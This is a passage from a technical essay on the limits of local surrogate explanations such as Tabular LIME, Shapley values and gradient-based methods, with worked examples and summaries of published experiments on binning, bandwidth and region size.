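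### Inputs in the same bins share one explanation

The samples, indicators and weights depend only on which bins x falls in, so two inputs that share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a kernel regression model trained on wine data. They explained the model's predictions for one wine and for another point drawn from the same bins, and the two explanations were indistinguishable.

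Binning partly answers the objection that each input needs a new surrogate, because one fit serves a whole box and the user can read the box's borders from the explanation. But those borders do not show where the surrogate is accurate, since it predicts a single number for the whole box and f usually varies inside it. There are also many boxes. Ten features with four bins each make 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million.

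If f is additive, meaning a sum of functions of one feature each, the user needs far fewer numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each coefficient then depends only on the part of f that uses that feature. It also depends only on the feature's own bin, so with four bins per feature, 40 coefficients cover every possible input to a model with ten features. Refitting for each input would add only sampling noise. But the 40 coefficients are a coarse description of f, with one step per bin whatever the shape of f.

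Because inputs in the same bins share an explanation, a small change to x has no effect on the coefficients unless it moves x across a bin border. Crossing a border may change them completely. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these jumps could account for the instability other researchers had observed in explanations of slightly different inputs.

Another favourable result is that a feature that f does not use gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. For such a feature, the average of f is the same inside and outside the bin, because the algorithm samples the other features independently of it. In a test on the wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg trained a model that ignored the last six features, and all six coefficients were about zero. This holds even if an unused feature is strongly correlated with one that f does use. For example, if a lender's model uses income but not postcode,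 Tabular LIME will give postcode a coefficient of about zero even if the two are correlated. The drawback of independent sampling is that the algorithm evaluates f on combinations of values that may never occur in the data.

A coefficient of zero is poor evidence that f ignores a feature. The applicant in the third income bin, for example, gets a coefficient of zero for a feature that f uses heavily. A clearly non-zero coefficient is still good evidence that f uses the feature.

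### A local explanation from a nearly global sample

Tabular LIME is equally likely to sample from any bin of a feature, wherever x lies. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that the resulting sample resembles a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and that the weights offset this.

With the default bandwidth, the weights favour samples near x only slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75d) for d features. A sample that lies outside x's bin on every feature then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, whatever the number of features. The LIME Python package's documentation gives a slightly smaller default, 0.75√d, which lowers this weight to 0.41. Close samples are also scarce. With ten features and four bins per feature, a sample shares an average of 2.5 bins with x, and most sets of 5,000 samples contain none that shares nine or more.

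The bandwidth doesn't matter for an additive f, because it drops out of the formula, but it matters a great deal if features interact. Suppose a model has ten features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10, and f is the product of the first two. At an input where the first feature is 1 and the second is 7, f rises by 7 for each unit increase in the first. If the second feature stayed in its own bin, the comparison between bins would give the first a coefficient of 25. Under the first of the two default bandwidths, the formula gives 0.42, because the algorithm averages over nearly all values of the second feature and the positive and negative effects of the first almost cancel. With 5,000 samples, the random error in the coefficient is about 1, so even its sign is unreliable.

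Explanations of decision trees have a similar problem. A tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts a constant in each. For a function f that is 1 in one rectangle and 0 elsewhere, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the explanation for an input x can have large coefficients even when x is far from the rectangle, provided that x shares a bin with it on some feature. Suppose there are two features with four bins each, and f is 1 in one of the 16 cells. For an input in that cell, the default bandwidth gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.32. For an input three cells away along the second feature, the coefficient is still 0.23, although f is flat around that input. The weights do not reflect the distance because, for each feature, the algorithm considers only whether a sample is in x's bin.

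Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a tree trained to reproduce a two-dimensional bump. The first feature's coefficient stayed high at two inputs far from the bump but aligned with it. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because alignment is then rarer, and suggest that weights based on actual distance might reduce them. The results extend to random forests, because a forest averages its trees' predictions and the coefficients average in the same way.

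Changing the bandwidth can even reverse an explanation. In experiments on the wine data, one feature's coefficient was negative at some bandwidths and positive at others. This can happen only if f has interactions, since otherwise the bandwidth does not affect the formula.

### Why small bandwidths give empty explanations

Using a smaller bandwidth to compensate for a global sample can leave the user with no explanation. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used Tabular LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data. With σ = 0.1 in the weighting formula exp(−D²/σ²), every coefficient was zero and the surrogate predicted a constant. They attribute such failures to LIME's design, because it often represents inputs by on/off indicators and uses the bandwidth only to weight its samples, not to draw them.

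Gaudel and colleagues had switched binning off for the test on the wine data, so bins cannot explain that result, but the mismatch between sample and bandwidth can. Without bins, LIME draws each feature from a Gaussian as wide as the training data. Consider ten independent features, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with the sample centred on x. The nearest of 5,000 samples is then typically about 1 unit away. With σ = 0.1, a sample at that distance has a weight of exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. LIME also includes x itself in the sample, with a weight of 1, so x is the only point that still counts, and one point cannot determine a slope. *Green LIME* (2025) likewise observes that many of LIME's samples are irrelevant because their weights are barely larger than zero.

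The ridge penalty causes the zero coefficients. Its size is fixed, so once the total weight of the other samples is small enough, the penalty outweighs them and pushes every coefficient towards zero. Without the penalty, tiny weights would not have this effect, because least squares depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) analyses LIME with on/off features and no penalty. In that setting, as the bandwidth shrinks, the coefficients approach the change in f's output when one feature at a time is removed, which is a meaningful explanation.

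The straight line with four bins separates the two causes. Without a penalty, the coefficient at x = 1 is 3.33 at every bandwidth. With 5,000 samples and the default penalty of 1, it is 3.33 at ν = 0.87, about 1.86 at ν = 0.25 and practically zero at ν = 0.1. This also explains an inconsistency in Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis. They state that all coefficients go to zero as the bandwidth does, and their plots show this, but the plots come from runs with a penalty. Their formula for linear models has no penalty and does not contain the bandwidth.

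Removing the penalty would not solve the problem in practice. If hardly any samples lie near x, the coefficients are estimated from very little information and vary from run to run. The number of samples the theorem requires grows steeply once ν falls below 1. *GLIME* (2023) reports unstable explanations at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5, and surrogates that explained almost none of the variation in f's outputs. But in a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), smaller bandwidths recovered the known structure of the data more clearly. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths, which avoid empty explanations but make the sample more global.

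Gaudel and colleagues instead change the sampling. For tables, their method, S-LIME, draws samples from a Gaussian centred on x, whose width is the bandwidth, and weights them equally. As the bandwidth shrinks, the samples move closer to x and the coefficients approach the gradient of f. In one test, they set S-LIME and LIME to their best-fitting bandwidths and measured how many of the features used by a logistic regression each method found. On the Compas data about reoffending, S-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52 per cent. On diabetes data, S-LIME again found all of them and LIME found 88 per cent.

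The two methods performed about equally well on decision trees. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a very local S-LIME explanation is all zeros, which is correct but of little use. S-LIME also cannot explain text models, because it needs inputs that can change by small amounts and a word is either present or absent.

### Why people use ranges, and what could replace quartiles

The main defence of bins is that people find ranges easier to read. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that "high sugar content" may match human thinking better than "70g of sugar per 100g of a product". Garreau and von Luxburg also count ranges among LIME's attractions, since an explanation can then show that a low value of a feature is important, rather than only naming the feature.

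This is a good argument for ranges when the user's question is a comparison, such as whether being in a particular income bracket counted against an applicant. It doesn't help an applicant who asks what an extra 1,000 of income would do, because the explanation stays the same unless the raise crosses a border. It also doesn't justify quartiles in particular. Their borders depend on how incomes are distributed in the training data, and may not match what people call a high income or the point where f's response to income changes. *LIMEtree* (2020) calls the choice of a binning method arbitrary and gives quartiles as an example. Sokol and Flach add that a linear surrogate on bins loses the exact position of f's decision boundary, and that someone can manipulate the result by changing the distribution of the samples.

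Most users of the Python package will nevertheless get quartiles. According to its documentation, binning is on by default and uses quartiles unless the user chooses deciles, an entropy-based method or their own bins.

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins when users care about the exact value of x. Narrower bins make the explanation more specific, but the coefficient still does not measure the slope. For f(x) = x on [−10, 10], which has a slope of 1 everywhere, the coefficient approaches x as the number of bins grows. It then measures the feature's contribution at x, as in the version of LIME that Han and colleagues analysed.

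Switching off the bins does give slopes, but the software's other defaults can distort them. Unless the user changes a separate setting, the Python package centres its samples on the average of the training data instead of on x. For a sum of squared features with independent Gaussian data centred on zero, the slope estimated from a large sample is then only 64 per cent of the true slope with one feature, and 15 per cent with ten. Centring the samples on x gives the correct slope in this example. *LIMEtree* describes a surrogate without bins as fragile for tabular data, and Sokol and colleagues warn that leaving out the bins also removes one of the ways LIME keeps an explanation local. They recommend sampling locally, as S-LIME does. The user must also put all features on the same scale before comparing their weights.

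Another option is to base the bins on f. The R package localModel has used decision trees to choose bins since version 0.2.0 (ModelOriented, 2021), and Garreau and von Luxburg describe its bins as specific to each explained input. Bin borders chosen this way can fall where f's output changes. But the coefficients still compare one range with the rest, and two applicants with the same income may receive explanations that use different income ranges.

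Sokol and Flach go further and propose using a decision tree both to divide the data and to explain the prediction. Sokol and colleagues illustrate the difference on an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. Around one point, a linear surrogate without bins gave the two features weights of −1.10 and 0.69 and put part of one crescent in the wrong class. A tree surrogate followed the boundary more closely and gave a readable rule: the model predicts the blue class if the first feature is at most 0.265 or the second is above 0.609. The user can also see from such a rule, but not from a list of weights on quartiles, which change would alter the prediction. Sokol and colleagues selected the point to bring out the contrast, so the example does not show how often a tree would do better.

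## What theory shows about first-order accounts of change

Someone who asks what would change a prediction is asking about two inputs, the explained one and another. A slope describes f at only one of them. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, write the local explanation of a smooth f as its first-order Taylor expansion,

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀),

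where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient, the list of slopes at x₀. Multiplying each slope by the change in its feature and adding the products gives an estimate of the change in f. The estimate ignores whatever happens to the slopes between x₀ and x.

### One change, two estimates

Between 1 and 3, x² rises by 8, but the slope at 1, which is 2, implies a rise of 4, and the slope at 3, which is 6, implies a rise of 12. The two estimates average exactly 8, but only because the slope of x² grows at a constant rate. For x³, the true rise from 1 to 3 is 26, while the slopes at the two ends imply rises of 6 and 54, which average 30.

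If the slope only rises or only falls between the two inputs, the true change lies between the estimates made from the slope at each input. Otherwise it can lie outside both. For example, x³ rises by 2 from −1 to 1, but its slope is 3 at both ends, so both estimates are 6. Two surrogates can therefore agree and both be wrong about the change between their inputs.

Two queries to the model give the total change, but dividing it among the features is harder. If f = x₁² + 4x₂ and the input moves from (1, 1) to (3, 3), each feature contributes 8 to the rise of 16. Multiplying the slopes at the start by the distance each feature moves gives 4 for the first feature and 8 for the second, so the second looks twice as important. Using the slopes at the end gives 12 and 8, which reverses the ranking.

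Fong and Vedaldi identify another problem that remains even when the slopes are exact. The gradient of a linear image classifier is the same for every image, so it cannot show which parts of a particular image mattered. A first-order estimate of the effect of deleting part of the image instead multiplies each pixel's slope by its value. They conclude that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on which changes to the input it considers.

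### Jumps at borders the model does not have

The five equal pieces that approximate x² to within 0.1 on [0, 4] have slopes of 0.8, 2.4, 4.0, 5.6 and 7.2. A user who compares x = 1.55 with x = 1.65 sees the effect of a small increase change from 2.4 to 4.0, because two pieces meet at 1.6. The true slopes at those points are 3.1 and 3.3.

The outputs of these five pieces don't jump where the pieces meet, and following them from 1 to 3 gives a rise of 2.4 × 0.6 + 4.0 × 0.8 + 5.6 × 0.6 = 8, the true change in x². A piecewise description can give the change between distant inputs well if the user has every piece between them. It is less accurate about the effect of a small change, which the slope is meant to give. With pieces of width h, the error in the output shrinks as h², but the error in the slope shrinks only as h. Getting the slope of x² within 0.1 of its true value everywhere takes 40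 pieces instead of 5.

Similar jumps matter in monitoring, where people compare explanations from one moment to the next. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) examines a model that updates its predictions for intensive-care patients at every time step. For two patients, the paper compares explanations five minutes apart from GradientSHAP, a gradient-based method. The explanations differed sharply, although a patient's condition should rarely change that much in five minutes. Two records aren't enough to show how common this is, and they don't establish whether the method caused the difference or the model's own slopes had changed.

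*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score for how smoothly explanations change over time. The score is 1 if they evolve perfectly smoothly, and low if they change abruptly without a corresponding event in the input. The five slopes of x² would score lower because they jump at each border. The score should be paired with a measure of fidelity, because a method that returned the same explanation at every time step would score 1.

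According to the same paper, explanations should change little when an incremental update changes the model little. Whether they do depends on how the change in the model is measured. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to f changes no output by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. An exact first-order explanation would then differ greatly between two versions of a model whose predictions are nearly identical.

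### Interactions and steps

For f = x₁x₂, both slopes are zero at (0, 0), yet moving to (1, 1) raises the output by 1. Changing one feature at a time from (0, 0) doesn't reveal the effect either, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both zero. At (1, 1) both slopes are 1, so a first-order estimate of the change from moving back to (0, 0) is a fall of 2, twice the true fall. Each surrogate is accurate at its own point, but the effect depends on both features together, and a list with one number per feature can't represent it.

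A step function causes a different failure. Let f be 0 below x = 2 and 1 from there on, as in a decision tree with one split. The slope is zero everywhere except at the step, where it doesn't exist. A surrogate fitted over a region of some width smooths the step into a ramp, whose slope depends on the bandwidth and on how near the step is. Comparing f at two inputs avoids the ramp, but the result depends on the distance between them. Starting from x = 1.5, an increase of 0.4 changes nothing and an increase of 0.6 raises f by 1. Dividing by the distance makes matters worse, because the same jump then gives a rate of 1.67 for an increase of 0.6 and 0.5 for an increase of 2.

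### Two linear rules and a switch

A list of contributions can also credit features that play no part in the prediction at the explained input. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that both LIME and local Shapley values do this, even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction f(x), one starts with all features unknown and reveals their values one at a time, averaging f over the features still unknown at each stage. A feature's contribution is how much this average changes when its value is revealed, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. The Shapley values add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction.

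The counterexample is a model with six features and two linear rules. With all coefficients set to 1, as in one of the paper's experiments, it is

f = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and f = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0.

For an input with a negative x₆, only the first two features determine the output within the region. Amoukou and Brunel show that the third and fourth still get Shapley values proportional to each feature's distance from its average. In half of all orders, feature 3 is revealed before feature 6. The second rule might still apply at that point, so revealing feature 3 changes the expected output.

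The table shows this worked out for one input, with every feature spread evenly from −1 to 1. The last column uses Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for Tabular LIME, with four bins and a bandwidth of √(0.75d).

| Feature | Value | Slope of f | Shapley value | Tabular LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.49 |
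| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.02 |

Both methods rank the two inactive features above the two active ones, and tabular LIME also gives almost no weight to the feature that decides which rule applies. The slopes describe the active rule exactly, so the counterexample counts against methods that average over distant inputs, not against first-order explanation as such. But the slopes don't show the switch between rules at all. The slope of x₆ is zero, yet raising x₆ from −0.3 to 0.3 takes the output from 0.4 to 1.8.

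Amoukou and Brunel's theorem generalises the Shapley result to any f that divides the input space into boxes and applies a linear rule in each, provided the features are independent. The Shapley value is then a sum over all the boxes, including those that don't contain x. A box that doesn't contain x contributes through the feature orders in which j comes before every feature that places x outside that box. These are half of all orders if one feature separates x from the box and a quarter if three do, so more distant rules have less influence, but still some.

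The theorem is narrower than some of the paper's language suggests. Amoukou and Brunel object to methods that credit features even when they have no influence on the output. But their formula gives a Shapley value of zero to a feature that appears in no rule and defines no border, like feature 5 in the table. The features wrongly credited are ones that f uses elsewhere. The paper also extends the conclusion to ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks because their regions are generally not boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

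The paper offers experiments on LIME but no theorem. In one experiment, LIME gave non-zero scores to features 1 and 3 for inputs with a negative x₆. The printed description gives both features coefficients of zero in that test, which would make the scores sampling noise, so the description probably contains a misprint. The calculation in the table is better evidence that the problem is real.

A second experiment ran each method on the two-rule model and measured the share of active features it ranked in its top two. LIME scored 53 per cent and Shapley values 41 per cent. A method that cannot tell the two rules apart would score about 50 per cent, so LIME's result fits the calculation. Exact Shapley values, however, should score about 80 per cent if the ranking leaves out feature 6, as the paper describes, because an active feature has three times the weight of an inactive one. Something other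 than the theorem must have lowered the measured score.

Shapley values can fairly be defended as measuring what each feature's value adds for someone who doesn't yet know the others. Feature 3 matters in that sense, since nobody can rule out the second rule before learning x₆. But this doesn't help a user who wants to change the prediction, because raising x₃ has no effect here unless x₆ changes too, and the Shapley column doesn't show that condition. Amoukou and Brunel respond by explaining whole regions at once, with a method called R-LOCO.

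### Adding higher-order terms

The most direct remedy for a missing curve is to add the next terms of the Taylor expansion. For a change of dᵢ in each feature,

f(x₀ + d) ≈ f(x₀) + Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ Σ hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ.

The gᵢ are the slopes. Each hᵢⱼ is a second derivative, the rate at which the slope of feature i changes as feature j changes. For x² from 1 to 3, the first-order part is 4 and the second-order part is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which add up to the true change of 8. For x₁x₂ at (0, 0), the slopes contribute nothing, so the whole change of 1 comes from the interaction term.

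When f is quadratic, second-order terms can replace a very large number of linear pieces. Approximating the sum of ten squares on a grid takes hundreds of billions of linear pieces, but ten slopes and ten second derivatives from a single input describe it exactly everywhere. For the exponential model of Crabbe and colleagues, extra terms only widen the range over which the estimate is accurate. Where the weighted sum is 2, the second-order estimate is 5 and the third-order estimate is 6.3, while the true value is 7.4.

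The price is the number of terms that a person has to read.

| Features | Slopes only | Up to second order | Up to third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 65 | 285 |
| 30 | 30 | 495 | 5,455 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,150 | 176,850 |

Most of these terms may be close to zero, in which case a method can report just the large ones. It still has to find them, though, and fitting every term without strong assumptions takes at least as many samples as there are terms.

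Second derivatives also fail for the same models as slopes do, only earlier. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere even if the network imitates x₁x₂ closely. A difference over a definite step still detects the interaction. For two features moving from 0 to 1, the score is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which equals 1 for x₁x₂ and 0 for any sum of one-feature functions. It takes four queries per pair, or fewer when pairs share queries. As with any finite difference, the result depends on the chosen steps, and on where the other features stay fixed.

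Duell, Fan and Seisenberger, in *Towards Polynomial Adaptive Local Explanations for Healthcare Classifiers*, fit a curved surrogate instead. Their method, PALE, samples around an input as LIME does but fits polynomials of several degrees and keeps the best. They tested it on a classifier that predicted whether lung cancer patients would survive more than six months, using artificial records derived from English cancer data. Across 25 patients, the surrogate's error fell as its degree rose.

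That result is weaker than it looks because every quadratic is also a cubic, so a higher degree can hardly fit the same samples worse. Duell and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting. A full cubic in the 23 features listed for one patient has 2,599 terms. The top features in the quadratic surrogate for that patient were weight, one of the cancer-staging features and the treatment outcome. In the cubic, the cancer registration code replaced weight. That code appears to be a label rather than a quantity, so its slope has no obvious meaning.

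PALE also loses part of the benefit of fitting a polynomial, because it shows the user only the polynomial's slopes at the patient's own values. A better-fitting polynomial may estimate those slopes more accurately, but the user still receives a first-order account that leaves out the curvature and interactions in the surrogate.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Another way to recover the whole change is to follow the slopes from one input to the other. If a path γ(t) leads from input a to input b as t goes from 0 to 1, then for a smooth f

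f(b) − f(a) = ∫ ∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt.

Each feature's share is the integral of its own slope along the path, and the shares add up to the true change, a property called *completeness*. For x² from 1 to 3, the integral of 2x is 8. For x₁x₂ on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both slopes rise from 0 to 1 and each feature gets ½. Integrated Gradients applies this to a single prediction, using a straight path from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the actual input.

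The shares depend on the path. If x₁ and x₂ rise to 1 one after the other, the second to rise gets the whole change in x₁x₂. The straight line splits the credit equally, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about f. The shares also don't reveal the interaction, because ½x₁ + ½x₂ would produce the same two numbers for this change. The calculation also needs f's gradient at many points, or enough queries to estimate it. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the integral misses the entire change.

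A path can also cross inputs that never occur. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with hospital records. Replacing removed values with zeros made the records look much less realistic than replacing them with the previous measurement. The paper's index of unrealistic data was 0.84 for zeros and 0.09 for repeated measurements.

### Changes over time and between model versions

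Kim and colleagues study models that update a prediction as new measurements arrive. A patient whose sepsis risk is now 50 per cent has improved if the risk was 90 per cent an hour ago, but has worsened if it was 10 per cent. If the model receives the same input in both cases, an explanation of the current prediction alone is also the same. In another of their examples, a patient's risk rises from 10 to 90 per cent and then falls to 70. A conventional explanation at the last step still identifies the features behind the high risk, but the clinician wants to know what caused the fall.

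Subtracting the earlier explanation from the later one gives the change in a model's output only for some methods. For example, x² increases by 8 when x goes from 1 to 3. The slopes at these points are 2 and 6, so subtracting them gives 4, which is the change in slope. Multiplying each slope by its value of x gives 2 and 18, a difference of 16. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero gives contributions of 1 and 9, whose difference is the correct 8.

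Kim and colleagues prove that the subtraction is exact if the method is complete, uses a fixed reference input, and is linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. For a model whose input is a sliding window of measurements, the change is then the sum of the contributions from measurements entering the window, leaving it, and shifting position within it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the theorem's conditions. LIME doesn't, because its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

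For methods the theorem does not cover, Kim and colleagues define a new function, the later prediction minus the earlier one, and explain it directly. They adapted 14 existing methods this way, including LIME, though each pair of times needs a new calculation. The difference is the right thing to explain, but a linear surrogate of it still has the weaknesses of using one slope per feature.

SWING integrates slopes along a path through the patient's observed windows of data. It is complete, and swapping the two times gives the opposite answer. It did better than the alternatives in its developers' experiments, though largely on measures they proposed themselves. *DeltaSHAP* pursues the same goal with Shapley values and aims to report both the size and the direction of each feature's effect in real time.

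When the data or the model changes, the practice closest to refitting is to compare snapshot explanations taken at different dates. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds such comparisons limited as accounts of how and why a system's behaviour changes. The limitation is partly mathematical, because two lists of slopes at one input show how the slopes differ there but not which other inputs the two versions of a model disagree on.

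*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) addresses that question with a method called DeltaXplainer, which trains a decision tree to identify where two models' predictions differ and presents its branches as rules. The experiments simulated retraining on one synthetic and two real datasets. A rule such as "the predictions differ for incomes between 30,000 and 40,000" covers a whole region without fitting a surrogate at each input. The rule describes where a change occurred, but the user may need another explanation to learn why. A tree that captures every difference may also grow too large to read.

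### Measuring the change directly

If the user has a specific change in mind, the simplest approach is to make that change and query f again. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) builds an explanation method on this idea. Its *forward marginal effect* is a finite difference over a step whose size the user chooses. The step can change several features at once, so for x₁x₂ it correctly gives 1 for the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It also works for decision trees, where slopes are useless.

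*fmeffects* (Löwe, 2023) describes software for these effects and notes that people typically average them over a dataset. An average can hide the effect altogether. For example, the slope of x² averages zero over inputs spread evenly from −2 to 2, although it is nonzero everywhere except at x = 0. The software can instead average within subgroups, which restores some detail but again requires the user to divide the input space into regions.

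The size of the step is both the strength and the weakness of the method. An applicant who asks about 5,000 of extra income gets an exact answer about the model's output for 5,000. The answer doesn't say what 2,500 would do, and dividing it by two assumes the straight line that the method was meant to avoid. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a *non-linearity measure*. They draw the line that joins f's values at the two inputs and compute its squared error along the way. They compare this with the squared error of a constant equal to f's average over the same stretch:

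measure = 1 − (error of the line) / (error of the constant).

A value of 1 means that f is exactly linear between the two inputs. For x² from 1 to 3 the measure is 0.90, so halving the step would roughly halve the effect. The approximation is loose, since the first half of the step contributes 3 and the second half 5. For x² from −1 to 1, the effect is zero and the measure is −5, which indicates that f changed in between and returned to its starting value.

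The measure doesn't identify the kind of non-linearity. A single jump halfway between two inputs and the smooth curve x² from 0 to 4 get similar scores, 0.67 and 0.625. Half the step doesn't produce half the effect in either case. The measure also needs extra queries along the line between the two inputs, and it covers only that line. With ten features, a user could change 1,023 different combinations, even with one step size per feature, so someone who doesn't know which change to ask about still needs a summary such as the gradient.

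### When first order is enough

A slope is enough if it changes little over the step the user cares about. The error over a step of length t is at most Mt²/2, where M is again the limit on the second derivative of f, here in every direction. For x² at 1, the estimate from the slope is within 5 per cent of the true increase for steps up to about 0.1.

Users who only want to know the direction of a change can rely on the slope over much larger steps. The output changes in the direction the slope implies as long as the step length t is less than 2s/M, where s is the size of the slope along the step. At x = 1, with s = 2 and M = 2, that distance is 2. As x decreases from 1, x² stays below its starting value of 1 until x reaches −1. An applicant who asks whether more income would help may therefore get a reliable answer from a surrogate that is badly wrong about how much it would help.

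Sometimes a different scale removes the curvature. The exponential survival model is far from linear, but its logarithm is exactly linear, so one list of coefficients describes the logarithm for every input. Logistic regression is likewise linear in log-odds, though not in probabilities. The user then has to interpret an effect on log-odds, when their question was probably about the probability.

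For most black-box models nobody knows M, and for a tree no finite M exists. A user with query access can still test a first-order claim at the input they care about by making the change and comparing the model's new output with the estimate. One extra query can reveal the error in the estimate for x₁x₂ at (0, 0), if the user thinks to change both features together.

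## Experiments on how large a region one surrogate can cover

Experiments can measure how large a region a linear surrogate accurately covers even when the curvature of f is unknown. Researchers fit surrogates over regions of different sizes, or let an algorithm choose the region, then compare the surrogates with f.

### Changing the size and position of the region

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) gave early evidence that LIME's default region can be far too large. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points in two classes shaped like interlocking crescents, then drew the linear border that LIME fitted for each of three points. The three borders had similar slopes, but the forest's border ran in a different direction near each point. LIME also matched the forest less well near the explained points than over a wide area,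 even though a local explanation is meant to be accurate near the point it explains.

Laugel and colleagues tried two remedies. The first narrows LIME's bandwidth, which they tuned separately for each dataset. The second, Local Surrogate, moves the region by searching outwards from x in growing spheres until it finds a point that f puts in the other class. It then samples evenly from a ball around that point and fits a line there. They compared the methods on the crescents and on four real datasets, using random forests of 200 trees for the real ones. They scored each surrogate by its AUC inside a ball around x, with a radius of 5 per cent of the distance from x to the farthest data point. An AUC of 1 means the surrogate separates f's two classes perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

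| Dataset | LIME, default bandwidth | LIME, tuned bandwidth | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The paper reports that Local Surrogate beats both versions of LIME by 0.08 to 0.18, but that is its margin over the default version. Its margin over the tuned version is 0.01 to 0.15. Tuning helped a lot on the crescents, which have two features, and hardly at all on the real datasets, which have more. This is to be expected, given that LIME's sample is nearly global.

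Local Surrogate describes the nearest decision border, which is a slightly different aim from LIME's. This suits a refused loan applicant who wants to know what separates them from acceptance, but the method needs classes, so it has no obvious version for a model that predicts a number. AUC is undefined in a ball that contains only one class, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a ball with a small radius may not reach the border. The average scores may therefore mainly describe inputs close to a border.

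*Understanding surrogate explanations*, which three of the same researchers co-wrote, varies the radius more systematically. The researchers trained a neural network on the crescents, sampled 2,000 points evenly from a ball around one input and fitted a logistic regression, then repeated the sampling and fitting with smaller balls. The surrogate became more accurate as the ball shrank, until further shrinking made little difference. The first feature's coefficient was positive at the largest of four radii and negative at the smaller ones.

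To see whether chance could explain the reversal, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a fresh sample of 200 points. The average coefficient still crossed zero as the radius grew. The function f(x) = x³ − x shows how this can happen. Its slope at x = 0 is −1, but the least-squares line over the interval from −a to a has a slope of 0.6a² − 1, which is positive once a exceeds about 1.29. Both signs are correct for their own regions, so a coefficient means little without its radius, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

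The same study fitted decision trees to a model trained on concentric circles. Without a limit on depth, the trees stayed accurate at every radius and became simpler as the region shrank. On diabetes data, smaller regions also allowed more accurate sparse regressions. The researchers recommend that users look at a range of radii instead of trusting one. That is good advice for the crescents, where a person can see the border. But most of the evidence comes from datasets with two features, so it is of little help in estimating the size of usable regions when there are dozens.

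Later work has mostly kept LIME's framework and changed how it samples. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists variants that choose samples by the surrogate's uncertainty, by attention weights, or from a model of the data's distribution. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also changes the surrogate. Its method, HF-LIME, samples from a ball and fits MARS, a regression that can bend at points chosen from the data. At LIME's default bandwidth, HF-LIME had significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. Because both the sampling and the surrogate changed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from allowing bends.

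### Letting the model or the data choose the region

A fixed bandwidth gives every input a neighbourhood of the same size, although f may be nearly straight around one input and sharply curved around another. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) try to find the regions where f is roughly linear and use those instead of a bandwidth.

MASALA plots each feature separately against f's predictions for the available data. It fits a small regression around each point, then groups points with similar local slopes, feature values and local density. It merges groups that contain too little data or cover too narrow a range. This divides each feature into intervals, much as Tabular LIME does, but the borders depend on f. To explain x, MASALA collects the data points that fall in the same interval as x on every feature and fits one linear model to them.

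With nine features, as in one of MASALA's tests, three intervals per feature give 19,683 cells, more than the 19,138 observations in that dataset. Correlated features concentrate the data in fewer cells, but some cells will hold too few points to determine nine slopes. MASALA also looks for linearity in one feature at a time. If f = x₁x₂ and both features are spread evenly around zero, plotting f against either feature shows no slope, so the slopes provide no basis for dividing the space.

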